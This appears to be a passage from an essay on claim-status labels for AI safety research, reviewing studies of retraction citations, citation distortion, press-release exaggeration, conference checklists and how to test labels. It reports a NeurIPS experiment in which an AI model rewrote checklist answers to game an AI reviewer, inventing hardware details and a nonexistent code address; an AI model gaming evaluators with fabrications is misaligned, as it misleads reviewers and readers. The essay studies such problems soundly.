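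The benefits of a correction can last for several weeks, according to Ecker and colleagues, but in some studies they wore off sooner. A programme should therefore repeat an important retraction, for example in its next paper on the subject.

Conjectures are a different case because nobody asserted them, but people may still remember the claim and forget its status. Ecker and colleagues report that people often forget where they learned something, and that repetition makes both true and false claims seem truer. The effect can last for months. A team that mentions the same conjecture in every talk may therefore make it sound established, even if the team labels it a conjecture each time.

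### Citation

Researchers often cite retracted papers as if they were still valid. This suggests that authors who have forgotten a paper's label may not check it again when they cite the paper, even though they could.

According to a weekly round-up from Retraction Watch, *Scientific ghosts* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Information Science*, found that 94% of retracted articles in the Nature Index, a selection of prestigious journals, were still cited after retraction. An article cited once after retraction counts the same toward this figure as one cited a thousand times.

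Hsiao and Schneider found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026). About 95% of those passages therefore didn't mention it. Readers could easily confuse this figure with the share of retracted articles that people still cite, which is also about 95%.

The 94% figure probably doesn't hold for retracted papers in general. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 212 of them (53%) were cited at least once by work published a year or more after the retraction. The one-year gap is sensible because some authors finish their manuscripts before a retraction and publish them afterwards, but it lowers the percentage, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Most retracted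 papers are seldom cited after that first year, though a few remain popular. The median paper in the sample had one late citation, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

Popular retracted papers can do much more damage. Tesseract Academy found that 29% of the citations with known dates to the most-cited retracted works came after the retraction. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism has had 1,171 citations since *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. Some of those citations no doubt come from discussions of the scandal, so not every late citation is a mistake.

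Still, for decades few authors citing a retracted paper have mentioned the retraction. Chemistry World's *Citing withdrawn studies can lead to the persistence of discredited findings* describes two studies by Budd and colleagues. The earlier one covered papers from 1966 to 1996 and found that fewer than 8% of later citations noted the withdrawal. The other found that about 6% did for articles retracted between 1997 and 2009. Hsiao and Schneider's figure was 5.4%, so easier online access to journals doesn't seem to have helped much, although the samples differ.

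Late notices are part of the reason researchers keep citing problematic papers. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a group of clinical trials with suspected irregularities. Journals that acted on them published notices an average of five years after the papers appeared. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, so many researchers had cited the trials before any notice came out. The timing also makes a notice's effect hard to measure, because citations would have started falling around then anyway.

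### Registers that disagree

An author can check a public register to see whether a paper has been retracted, but the answer depends on the register. Tesseract Academy compared four registers and found 137,243 items listed as retracted in at least one. Only 26,407 (19%) were in all four, and 43% were in just one.

This exaggerates the disagreement about actual papers, because OpenAlex lists 40,430 retraction notices as retracted research. Leaving those notices out raises the agreement to about 27%. Europe PMC, another of the four registers, mainly covers biomedicine, so it can't be expected to list a retracted physics paper.

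Comparing Retraction Watch's database with Crossref's own records is more informative, since Crossref now publishes both. They agree on 72% of the papers that either lists. Crossref's records mark 20,458 papers as retracted that Retraction Watch's database doesn't include, and Retraction Watch's database includes 1,798 that Crossref's records don't mark as retracted.

Some labels fail for reasons as trivial as a typo. One paper's title begins with "RETRACTED", but its Crossref record gives the status as "retration". Software that searches for the correct spelling misses the warning, even though anyone who reads the title sees it.

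An AI safety programme would have the same problem if it kept one status in its ledger, another on its website and a third in the paper. The simplest solution is to make the ledger the only official record and have the other pages copy the status from it automatically. That wouldn't fix copies that other people have already made.

### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

Authors can also change a claim's status without deciding to. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected every English-language PubMed paper that discussed the claim, 242 in all, and traced the 675 citations they used to discuss it.

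Part of the story was a narrower claim that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears. One early paper said only that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before holes form in the muscle fibres, although nobody had run a new experiment in between. Greenberg calls this "citation transmutation". The narrower claim appeared in 27 papers as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of their 37 citations for it were to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

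The main claim gained support in other ways:

- *Citation bias*: ten papers had experimental data on the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it and received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The six that weakened or contradicted it received the remaining 6%.
- *Amplification*: authors cited reviews that contained no data of their own. If one follows the chains of citations that support the claim, 95% pass through four reviews by a single research group.
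- *Citation diversion*: one paper had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

In three of the six neglected critical papers, which came from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for US government research grants.

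Greenberg's case involves a single claim in a single specialty, so it doesn't show how often hypotheses come to be treated as facts. But AI safety seems at least as vulnerable, because a few research groups produce many of the papers on a given topic and cite one another heavily. A ledger that recorded citations separately from evidence would have helped in Greenberg's case by showing that hundreds of citations led back to only four supportive data papers from one laboratory.

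The case is also a reason not to rely too much on careful wording. The original sentence included the word "may", but later authors dropped it. People who cite a paper usually paraphrase its claim, so they can drop a hedge that an exact quotation would keep.

Even experts on misinformation disagree about whether their colleagues have distorted a result. In an earlier meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin concluded that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". They measured debunking with a score that compared the influence a correction removed with the influence that remained, so a correction that removed half of a false claim's influence would score zero. The average score was 0.11, too close to zero to rule out chance, but this didn't mean that corrections had no effect.

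Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected to combining the two quantities and estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin reviewed the same 52 papers and counted six that did so, or 12%. The figure depends on how one reads some ambiguous sentences, and both teams have an interest in the answer. Either way, the phrase "not successful" encouraged the misunderstanding. "Corrections removed about as much influence as they left" would have been harder to misread, even for someone who never saw the definition.

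### Press releases

Most of the public learns of claims through journalists, who often work from press releases. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the original paper.

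| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release exaggerated | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists therefore seem to have added less of the exaggeration than people often assume. Of all the news stories, 39% overstated a causal claim. If the press releases were responsible for the difference in the table, accurate releases would have reduced this to about 18%. That is a big assumption, because Sumner and colleagues only observed what universities and journalists did. Universities may exaggerate more about the kinds of findings that journalists would have exaggerated anyway.

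Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats in the press releases put journalists off, as scientists and press officers may fear. Press releases with a caveat about a causal claim led to news coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one. Explicit caveats were rare, so the difference could easily be chance. Exaggerated press releases weren't clearly more likely to get coverage either.

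*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of two ways to add caution to press releases, using 312 releases. The first matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, with strong wording for experiments and cautious wording for correlations. The second added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A research programme has a similar choice between rewording a claim and labelling it.

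Sumner and colleagues found that when a press release stayed within the paper's causal claim, 82% of the news stories did too. So although individual words can be dropped, as "may" was in Greenberg's case, a main claim often keeps its original strength through at least one retelling by a journalist.

### AI models

AI models also retell research, and what they have learned may be out of date. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction, so a model could not learn of it from this data.

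Models can use a label when they see one. Gracia took 59 passages from European laws that contained serious errors and showed five models the original and corrected versions side by side. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version had a date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time.

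This test was easy because the label made the answer almost obvious. It also used legal texts, and the models did not have to write summaries. It is good evidence that larger models can follow a status label in the text they receive, but not that they would repeat the label when summarising a paper.

A label should be close to its claim. Many AI tools search a collection of documents and pass only a few relevant paragraphs to the model. If the claim is on page 3 of a paper and its label is in a table on page 20, the model may receive only the claim. If a short label were in the same sentence as the claim, the model would receive both.

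### One conjecture in four documents

Suppose the monitor team publishes its prediction before anyone has tested it. In one version of the paper, the team writes the claim as a plain statement and adds a tag. In another, it puts the status into the sentence. The claim might then change as follows:

| Document | Separate tag | Status in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "Conjecture: the monitor flags at least 80% of deceptive plans on coding tasks." | "We predict, but have not tested, that the monitor will flag at least 80% of deceptive plans on coding tasks." |
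| Abstract | "The monitor flags at least 80% of deceptive plans on coding tasks." | "We predict that the monitor will flag at least 80% of deceptive plans on coding tasks." |
| AI summary | "The monitor detects most deceptive plans." | "The authors predict that the monitor will detect most deceptive plans." |
| Policy brief | "Developers can now detect most deceptive plans by AI systems." | "Researchers expect monitors to detect most deceptive plans by AI systems." |

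The separate tag disappears at the first step, because an abstract is continuous prose with no obvious place for tags, and the sentence reads normally without one. Nothing in the text then shows the AI model or the policy adviser that the claim was a conjecture. Even if each summarised the previous document faithfully, the brief would still be wrong about the claim's status.

The version with the status in the sentence lasts longer because removing "we predict" would require rewriting the claim. This probably makes it harder to lose than "may", which an author can drop almost without noticing. But this version still becomes less accurate along the way. The abstract omits "have not tested", and by the policy brief a prediction about one monitor has become an expectation about monitors in general. The AI model's summary also omits the limit to coding tasks from both versions.

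Losses compound here too, even when each retelling is fairly reliable. If each of the three steps preserved the claim's strength 82% of the time, as the journalists did with accurate press releases, all three would preserve it about 55% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, since an abstract, an AI summary and a policy brief are not news stories.

The team could improve its chances by writing the abstract first and putting both the claim's status and its main limit in the sentence most people will quote. For example, it could write "We have not yet tested our prediction that the monitor catches most deceptive plans on coding tasks." This drops the 80% figure, which matters less to a policy adviser than the fact that nobody has tested the prediction.

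However carefully a claim is worded, its status can go out of date. If the monitor later fails its test, the policy brief will still say that researchers expect it to work. Including the date and the claim's identifier in the ledger would help, as in "untested as of March 2026 (claim 7)". An adviser who found the brief a year later would at least know that the status might have changed and where to check.

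## Does having to label claims change what authors write?

Having to choose a status label might change what an author writes, so labels could do some good even if readers ignored them and every summary dropped them. Suppose the team with the monitor for deceptive AI plans drafts the sentence "Our monitor stops deceptive agents". To label it, the team has to check what it tested. The evidence covers only one agent model on coding tasks, so the label "active" doesn't fit, and the easiest fix is to narrow the claim until it does.

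Labelling could also increase overclaiming. An author who would otherwise have softened or deleted a claim may instead keep it, label it "conjecture", and feel that this is honest enough. One essayist acknowledged adopting epistemic status notes as a way to publish half-baked ideas. Some half-baked ideas deserve readers, but people may later repeat a strong claim without its label.

Labels can make authors more careful about each claim and also more willing to publish claims. Suppose researchers in a programme publish ten claims a year and overstate three of them. With labels, they take more care but also feel free to publish more, and they overstate four claims out of twenty. The share of overstated claims has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the number has risen from three to four.

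No published trial appears to have randomly assigned authors to label their claims or leave them unlabelled, so the evidence on whether labelling changes what authors write is indirect.

### Deciding before the results are known

Psychology provides the most striking evidence that a publishing rule can change what authors report. Journals usually decide whether to publish a paper after seeing its results. For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the authors collect data, and promises to publish whatever they find if they follow the plan.

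Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is that registered reports suffer less from selective publication and produce fewer false positives. Selective publication alone could produce a gap this large. If 44% of all tests supported the hypothesis, and journals published all of those but only about one in 30 of the rest, 96% of published results would support the hypothesis. Some of the gap may not reflect bias, since researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

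A journal commits to publishing a registered report before anyone knows the result, so the authors don't need a positive finding to get published. This early commitment is what matters, and the label itself does very little. Printing "registered report" on a finished paper would change nothing, because the authors would already have decided which results to report and how to describe them. Authors usually choose a claim-status label at that later stage, when they know the result and want people to be impressed by it.

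A programme could copy the part that seems to work by publishing its prediction before testing its monitor, stating which label the claim would get for each possible outcome, and promising to report the outcome either way. I expect the promise would matter more than the choice of labels, but nobody seems to have tried this with claim statuses.

### Checklists at AI conferences

The closest thing to compulsory labelling on a large scale is the checklist that authors fill in when they submit a paper to an AI conference. Most of its questions are about whether the paper reports something, such as error bars, rather than how well the evidence supports its claims.

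NeurIPS introduced its checklist for all submissions in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) lists overclaiming among the reasons machine-learning results are hard to reproduce. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, though reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the others. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three-quarters in a year, but NeurIPS had also introduced a policy on sharing code, so the rise can't be attributed to the checklist. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the new measures improved the papers.

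*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) studied 10,405 checklists from four conferences on natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For eight of ten items, the share of authors who said they reported the item was higher than the share found in 50 papers that researchers had checked by hand before the checklist existed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it compares authors' claims about their papers with what checkers found in them. If only 71.5% of "yes" answers were accurate, as may have been the case for code at NeurIPS, an item that 70% of authors claimed to report would appear in about 50% of papers, so an apparent rise from 50% to 70% could reflect no real change. Reporting rates also hardly changed over the following year.

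Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but papers that answered "yes" to everything did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some authors had simply ticked every box, and recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable.

EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, did publish them in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 accepted papers and found many careless answers:

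- Of 2,074 explanations for a "no" in the main track, about 45% were empty or had at most ten words.
- In 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%), an author said that a whole group of questions didn't apply and then answered "yes" to one of them. (The abstract gives 6% for all checklists.)
- About one in six authors who answered "no" on whether they had discussed the risks of their work gave no explanation. When the question was about their use of AI assistants, only 3.1% left it blank.

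Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word explanation can be good, so the first figure probably exaggerates the problem. The contradictions are harder to excuse. Publishing the answers clearly didn't guarantee careful ones, but without the private answers from earlier years, nobody can tell whether it helped.

NeurIPS also asks authors whether the main claims in their abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope", which is much closer to a status label. The guidance says that claims should match the results and how far those results are likely to generalise, and that reviewers won't like a "no". An author who notices an overclaim can therefore either fix it or answer "yes" anyway.

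An experiment at NeurIPS 2024 gives some idea of how authors respond when their checklist answers are questioned. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an AI assistant that compared their checklists with their papers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). In 40 cases an author submitted the same paper to the assistant twice, and in 39 of them the author changed at least one explanation between submissions. More than half of the changed explanations at least doubled in length.

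Changes to the papers themselves seem to have been rarer. In a survey, 14 authors said they would improve their explanations and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned the abstract or introduction, where an overclaim reaches the most readers. These were volunteers, and few of them completed the survey. Still, authors who have to fill in a form seem mostly to improve their answers on it, whereas a claim-status scheme would need to make them edit the claim itself.

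### Programmes that regraded their own claims

Some research programmes have gone back over their claims and published what they found. *21 Honest Results*, a blog post, describes more than 1,200 AI-assisted research sessions about a mathematical operation built from exponentials and logarithms. The project had counted 957 "theorems" in its private log. One, which the post calls a metaphor, assigned insects, dogs and dolphins to different levels of complexity.

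The project then required a theorem to state a precise mathematical claim and have a complete proof that others could check. Its catalogue now has 21 theorems, six routine propositions, and four each of conjectures, observations, definitions and speculations. Describing this as "957 cut to 21" slightly overstates how many theorems came from the original audit, because only seven of the 21 did and later sessions added the rest. The post credits one of the seven to another researcher's paper.

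The project had used these six categories on its public board from the start, and the post describes that board as already clean. The inflated count built up in the private log, which didn't use the categories. This is consistent with the idea that choosing a category makes people more careful. But the difference could also arise because people may take more care with anything public, or because the AI assistant's output accumulated in the log.

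The log did have a status label, though, since "theorem" is one. The assistant applied it to almost everything, and the people running the project took the growing number of theorems as progress. Claims didn't have to pass any test to get the label, so it didn't prevent overclaiming, and it may have made the problem worse by making metaphors look like mathematics.

In *BeTaL-GBI*, a second self-audit, Spivey and Huang (2026) built a register of 99 claims from their own manuscripts and attached a test to each. The claims concern software that decides whether an AI system's proposals may change an organisation's records, such as a hospital's. They marked three claims "out of scope" because they lacked the equipment or evidence to test them. Of the remaining 96, 95 met the stated criteria.

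The failure concerned a lower limit for four parameters, meant to keep the condition number at or below 10,000. The condition number measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. An earlier manuscript gave the limit as about 0.066. In the new software's check, this value worked with the other three parameters fixed at 3, 4 and 5, but across the full range the manuscript specified, the condition number reached about 479,000, or 48 times the allowed maximum. The correct limit was about 0.326. Spivey and Huang kept the old figure, marked it "erratum" and put the correction beside it.

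This is a good example of how labelling is meant to work. The original number was right for one case, but the manuscript had applied it too widely, and nobody noticed until the register required a check of the claim as written. However, the calculation exposed the error, and an author who only had to pick a label might well have picked "active".

The 95 successes are weaker evidence because Spivey and Huang wrote both the claims and the criteria, so a high pass rate could mean sound claims or easy tests. They also warn against misreading the results of their software checks. All 148 passed, but a check can pass by confirming that a claim is wrong or out of scope.

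A register can also directly change a paper's wording. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) studied how to choose which code an AI model sees before it fixes a bug. Earlier researchers had anticipated one of the failures that Adkins and Trapaidze observed. Because their register of hypotheses recorded this, they credited the earlier work instead of claiming the failure as their own finding.

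All three cases are self-reports without a comparison group, so nobody knows what these authors would have written without their registers. People who publish an embarrassing audit are also probably more careful than most, and a project that audited itself and withheld the result would not appear among these cases.

### Gaming the labels

Once labels affect publication or funding, authors have a reason to choose them strategically. Navaie expects this problem with any checklist, and the proposed code for AI safety research includes seven mechanisms against it. None was designed for the four labels, but some come close to the likeliest tricks:

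| Trick | Nearest mechanism in Navaie's code | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Call everything a conjecture, so that nothing can count as an overclaim | A lottery that picks claims for outside teams to reproduce or attack | It draws only on claims about reducing catastrophic risk or justifying decisions such as a release |
| Present a doubtful assumption as scaffold, so that nobody asks for evidence | Random checks of the code, data and other files behind a paper | The files can be in order when the assumption is false |
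| Never retract anything | A public channel for reporting errors, which also shows how the authors responded | Authors can respond and still keep the label |
| Put the label where few people will read it | Required contents for red-team reports, including a public summary | It applies only to those reports |

The other three mechanisms are fingerprints of released files, which reveal unannounced changes; a public log of anything the authors withhold; and disclosure of any access to models, data or computing that outsiders lack.

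It seems that a laboratory could still avoid scrutiny by filing its strongest claims as exploratory work, because those claims never enter the lottery, though Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this. The code's definition of its top tier already offers a better safeguard, since it covers any claim that someone uses to justify a release. If the people who approve the release had to list the claims they relied on, an author couldn't avoid a check by calling one of them a conjecture.

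For scaffolds, a programme could borrow the code's rule for withheld material, which requires a date or condition for reconsidering each restriction. Each scaffold would get a review date, and the ledger would show it as overdue if nobody had justified keeping it by then. Burying the label is the easiest trick to prevent, because the programme can require authors to state the status in the same sentence as the claim, including in the abstract.

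Random checks are better at catching authors who deliberately mislabel many claims than those who do it once. If a conference checks 5% of claims, an author who mislabels one has a 5% chance of having it checked, while an author who mislabels ten has about a 40% chance of having at least one checked. If checkers recognise only half of the bad labels they examine, the second author's chance of being caught is about 22%. Conferences would therefore need to check the most consequential claims much more often.

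Nobody has tested any of the seven mechanisms as part of the code, which Navaie plans to trial in the last of four stages.

Another part of the NeurIPS experiment is the closest thing to a test of gaming. Goldberg and colleagues had an AI model rewrite authors' checklist explanations to get better scores from the AI assistant, without changing the papers. After three rounds, the scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. In one case the model had invented a description of computer hardware, and in another a web address for code that didn't exist. The assistant accepted both. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting fabricated details, but they're also better at writing plausible explanations.

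*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who made up their results could fill in a checklist as easily as an honest author. A well-written reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. The reason should point to something a checker can open and run, as most of Spivey and Huang's did.

### What honest labelling costs

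The most obvious drawback of labelling is the time it takes. An author can pick a label in seconds, but checking that it is right can mean rerunning an experiment or finding an outside team. Navaie accepts the extra work because it catches errors earlier, and suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. The code's lighter demands on exploratory work seem sensible, because researchers would soon stop writing ideas down if they had to defend each one they had.

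Labels could also make authors too cautious. Suppose an author gains one unit of reputation by calling a claim active instead of a conjecture, and loses ten if the programme later has to retract it. The author will choose "active" only when the claim has less than a 10% chance of failing, so even a warning about a dangerous model would be labelled a conjecture if it was 85% likely to be right. If there were no penalty for retraction, the same author would call everything active. To get accurate labels, a programme should therefore keep the penalty for an honest retraction fairly small and ask authors to justify labels that look too cautious.

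The most serious drawback may be that honest labels make a laboratory look weaker than a rival that admits no doubts. Navaie describes a similar coordination problem, in which each laboratory is put at a disadvantage by its own caution and gains little unless the others are cautious too.

The conference data give some reason to think the penalty for candour is small. In the checklists that Magnusson and colleagues studied, acceptance rates were 0.9 percentage points above average for "yes" answers and 0.7 points below for "no". Even that gap may arise because papers that leave things out are worse in other ways. But admitting that a paper doesn't report its running time is much less embarrassing than admitting that its main claim is a conjecture.

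Conferences could remove most of the disadvantage by requiring every author to label claims. Funders could pay for outside checks, and governments or companies buying AI systems could favour suppliers whose safety claims had passed them. But the labelling requirement would also apply to authors who see the labels as a nuisance, and the EMNLP checklists suggest that many of them would fill them in without much thought.

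## How can a programme test whether its labels work?

A research programme that adopts status labels can test them in three ways, all of which are easy to do badly. It can check whether its active claims hold up better than its conjectures, whether the labels change what its readers believe and do, and whether its authors overstate less than before.

### Labels against outcomes

To check labels against outcomes, the programme saves a copy of its claim ledger, waits perhaps two years, and counts what happened to the claims under each label. Authors shouldn't know the date of the copy in advance, or they may tidy up their labels for it. The programme should also define the outcomes before the wait begins. It could call a claim confirmed if an outside team repeats the result, narrowed if the claim holds only under tighter conditions, and withdrawn if the programme retracts it. Some invented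 results:

| Label on the saved copy | Claims | Confirmed | Narrowed | Withdrawn or refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 20 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Conjecture | 20 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

No withdrawals among 20 active claims looks excellent, but 20 is a small number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives a sensible answer even when the count is zero. If p is the observed share, n the number of claims and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

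Limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When p is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 20 claims that is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%, so the programme's long-run withdrawal rate could still be nearly one in six. If the programme leaves out the five unresolved claims, the upper limit rises to 20%. It would need 73 active claims without a withdrawal to lower the limit to 5%.

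Clarethium's *The record* (2026) is a real example of a public page that counts its own retractions. It reports none across 20 findings published between 23 March and 19 May 2026, and it separately lists hypotheses that failed before publication. The same 16% limit applies. Counting the 87 supported claims in those findings instead would give a limit of about 4%, but that is too low because claims within one finding probably share data and fail together. People had also had little time to find errors in the latest findings.

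A sample as small as forty claims can show that labels separate stronger claims from weaker ones, even though it can't show how often active claims fail. In the invented table, 15 active claims and 14 conjectures reached a clear outcome, and all six failures were conjectures. If the labels had nothing to do with failure, all six would be conjectures only about 0.6% of the time.

The best precedent for scoring verbal judgements in this way is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts made over about six years. The analysts used phrases such as "very unlikely" and, in internal versions of their reports, added a number such as 1 in 10. Two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

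Mandel and Barnes scored each forecast by its squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and the analysts got 0.074. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of events. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, and calibration error is how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. The analysts discriminated very well, and most of their calibration error came from being too cautious. Changing their 75% forecasts to 90% and their 90% forecasts to 100%, with similar changes at the low end, reduced the typical gap between forecast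 and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But Mandel and Barnes tested this adjustment on the same forecasts they used to choose it, and they advise other organisations to study their own record before copying it.

They also found more underconfidence in the forecasts that mattered most to policy. If AI safety researchers are similar, they may label their most important warnings too timidly, and a programme that only counted retractions would miss this.

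To calculate a Brier score, a programme would have to say in advance how often it expects claims under each label to survive, for example 90% for active claims and 30% for conjectures. It also has to decide, before it sees the results, whether narrowed claims count as survivors. In the invented table, 57% of the resolved conjectures survived if narrowed claims count and 36% if they don't, so the "conjecture" label would look far too cautious in the first case and about right in the second.

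If a programme's labels don't include probabilities, it could use a method from *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). Independent readers estimate the probability that the wording conveys, and the programme scores those estimates for accuracy. This tests the label as readers understand it, which may differ from what the author meant.

Medicine offers a more discouraging precedent. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested a version of GRADE on 160 bodies of evidence by checking whether each estimated effect stayed stable as new studies came in. Experts had expected at least 86% of the estimates graded "high" to stay stable, but only 71–76% did, depending on the definition of "stable". Only 17 estimates were graded "high", so the shortfall could be due to chance. Experts had expected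 at most 33% of the estimates with the lowest grade to stay stable, but 54% did, even by the strictest definition.

Given one estimate that stayed stable and one that changed, a reader using GRADE ratings would identify the stable one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. GRADE has a detailed procedure and trained graders, so a programme whose authors pick one of four words shouldn't assume its labels predict any better.

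### What can spoil the count

Vague claims are the most common obstacle to testing labels. The Canadian analysts made 2,315 unconditional forecasts, but 16% used words like "could" or "might", which Mandel and Barnes considered too imprecise to turn into a number. Of the rest, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. That left about two-thirds scorable. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes could code 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, or 56%.

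Leaving vague claims out of the count rewards authors for vagueness. A programme should report these claims in a separate column and also give the worst-case failure rate. In the invented table, the failure rate for active claims is 0% if all five unresolved claims are sound and 25% if all five are wrong.

Authors shouldn't judge the outcomes of their own claims. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that trial leaders gave their own trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the main outcome, and 43.3% of the trials did. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, and 13.4% did. The trial leaders were forecasting rather than judging past results, but the same optimism could easily lead an author to record a failed claim as "narrowed".

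A programme can also get a good score by making easy claims. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a reply to the Canadian study, pointed out that the analysts had been almost perfectly right on more than half of the questions, and that 96% of the forecasts concerned events less than a year away. Experts had rated the difficulty of each question only afterwards, when hindsight can make events look more predictable than they were. A programme should therefore ask outsiders to rate how risky each claim is when it saves the copy.

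Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats all errors as equally bad, so an analyst whose only error was about a world war would still score well. A safety programme could address this by reporting separately on the claims used to justify releasing a model.

Finally, a claim can survive for two years because nobody checked it, so the programme should pay outsiders to recheck a random sample under each label. It also needs a baseline, because readers may be able to spot weak claims without labels. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of people predicted whether social science findings would replicate and were right 76% and 78% of the time on the best measure. In the same research programme, researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them. If outsiders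 can sort a safety programme's claims that well from the text alone, labels have to be right more than 76% of the time to tell them much.

### A randomised test on readers

Labels and cautious wording may each affect readers, so a trial needs four versions of the text. For the invented monitor, the sentence that changes could be:

| | Confident wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| No label | "The monitor catches most deceptive plans on coding tasks." | "We predict, but have not tested, that the monitor catches most deceptive plans on coding tasks." |
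| Label | "Conjecture: the monitor catches most deceptive plans on coding tasks." | "Conjecture: we predict, but have not tested, that the monitor catches most deceptive plans on coding tasks." |

Each reader gets one version at random. Adams and colleagues used the same design in their trial of press releases. They left 89 unchanged, reworded 64, added an explicit statement about causation to 79, and did both to 80. This design shows whether a label has any further effect when the sentence is already cautious.

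The programme would measure four things:

- *Belief*: how likely readers think the claim is, from 0 to 100%. The text should also include well-supported claims, so that the programme can tell discernment from general doubt.
- *Recall*: whether readers can say a week later if anyone had tested the claim.
- *Willingness to build*: readers plan a procedure for releasing an AI agent with a fixed budget of hours, and choose between relying on the monitor and spending some of the hours testing it.
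- *Belief in the unlabelled claims beside it*, because of the implied truth effect.

The number of readers depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups,

Readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 390 readers in each group. A target that small is realistic, since the word "preprint" by itself changed credibility by only about 0.15.

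To find the label's average effect, the programme can combine the results for the two wordings, so it needs about 785 readers, or a little under 200 for each version. If the label lowers belief by 0.2 when the wording is confident but does nothing when it is cautious, the average effect is only 0.1, and the trial needs about 3,140 readers. The programme should also name one main outcome in advance. If it treats all four outcomes as equally important and tightens the significance threshold to allow for four chances of a false alarm, each group needs about 560 readers instead of 390. If a quarter of readers don't come back after a week, the programme has to start with about 520 per group to have 390 left for the recall test.

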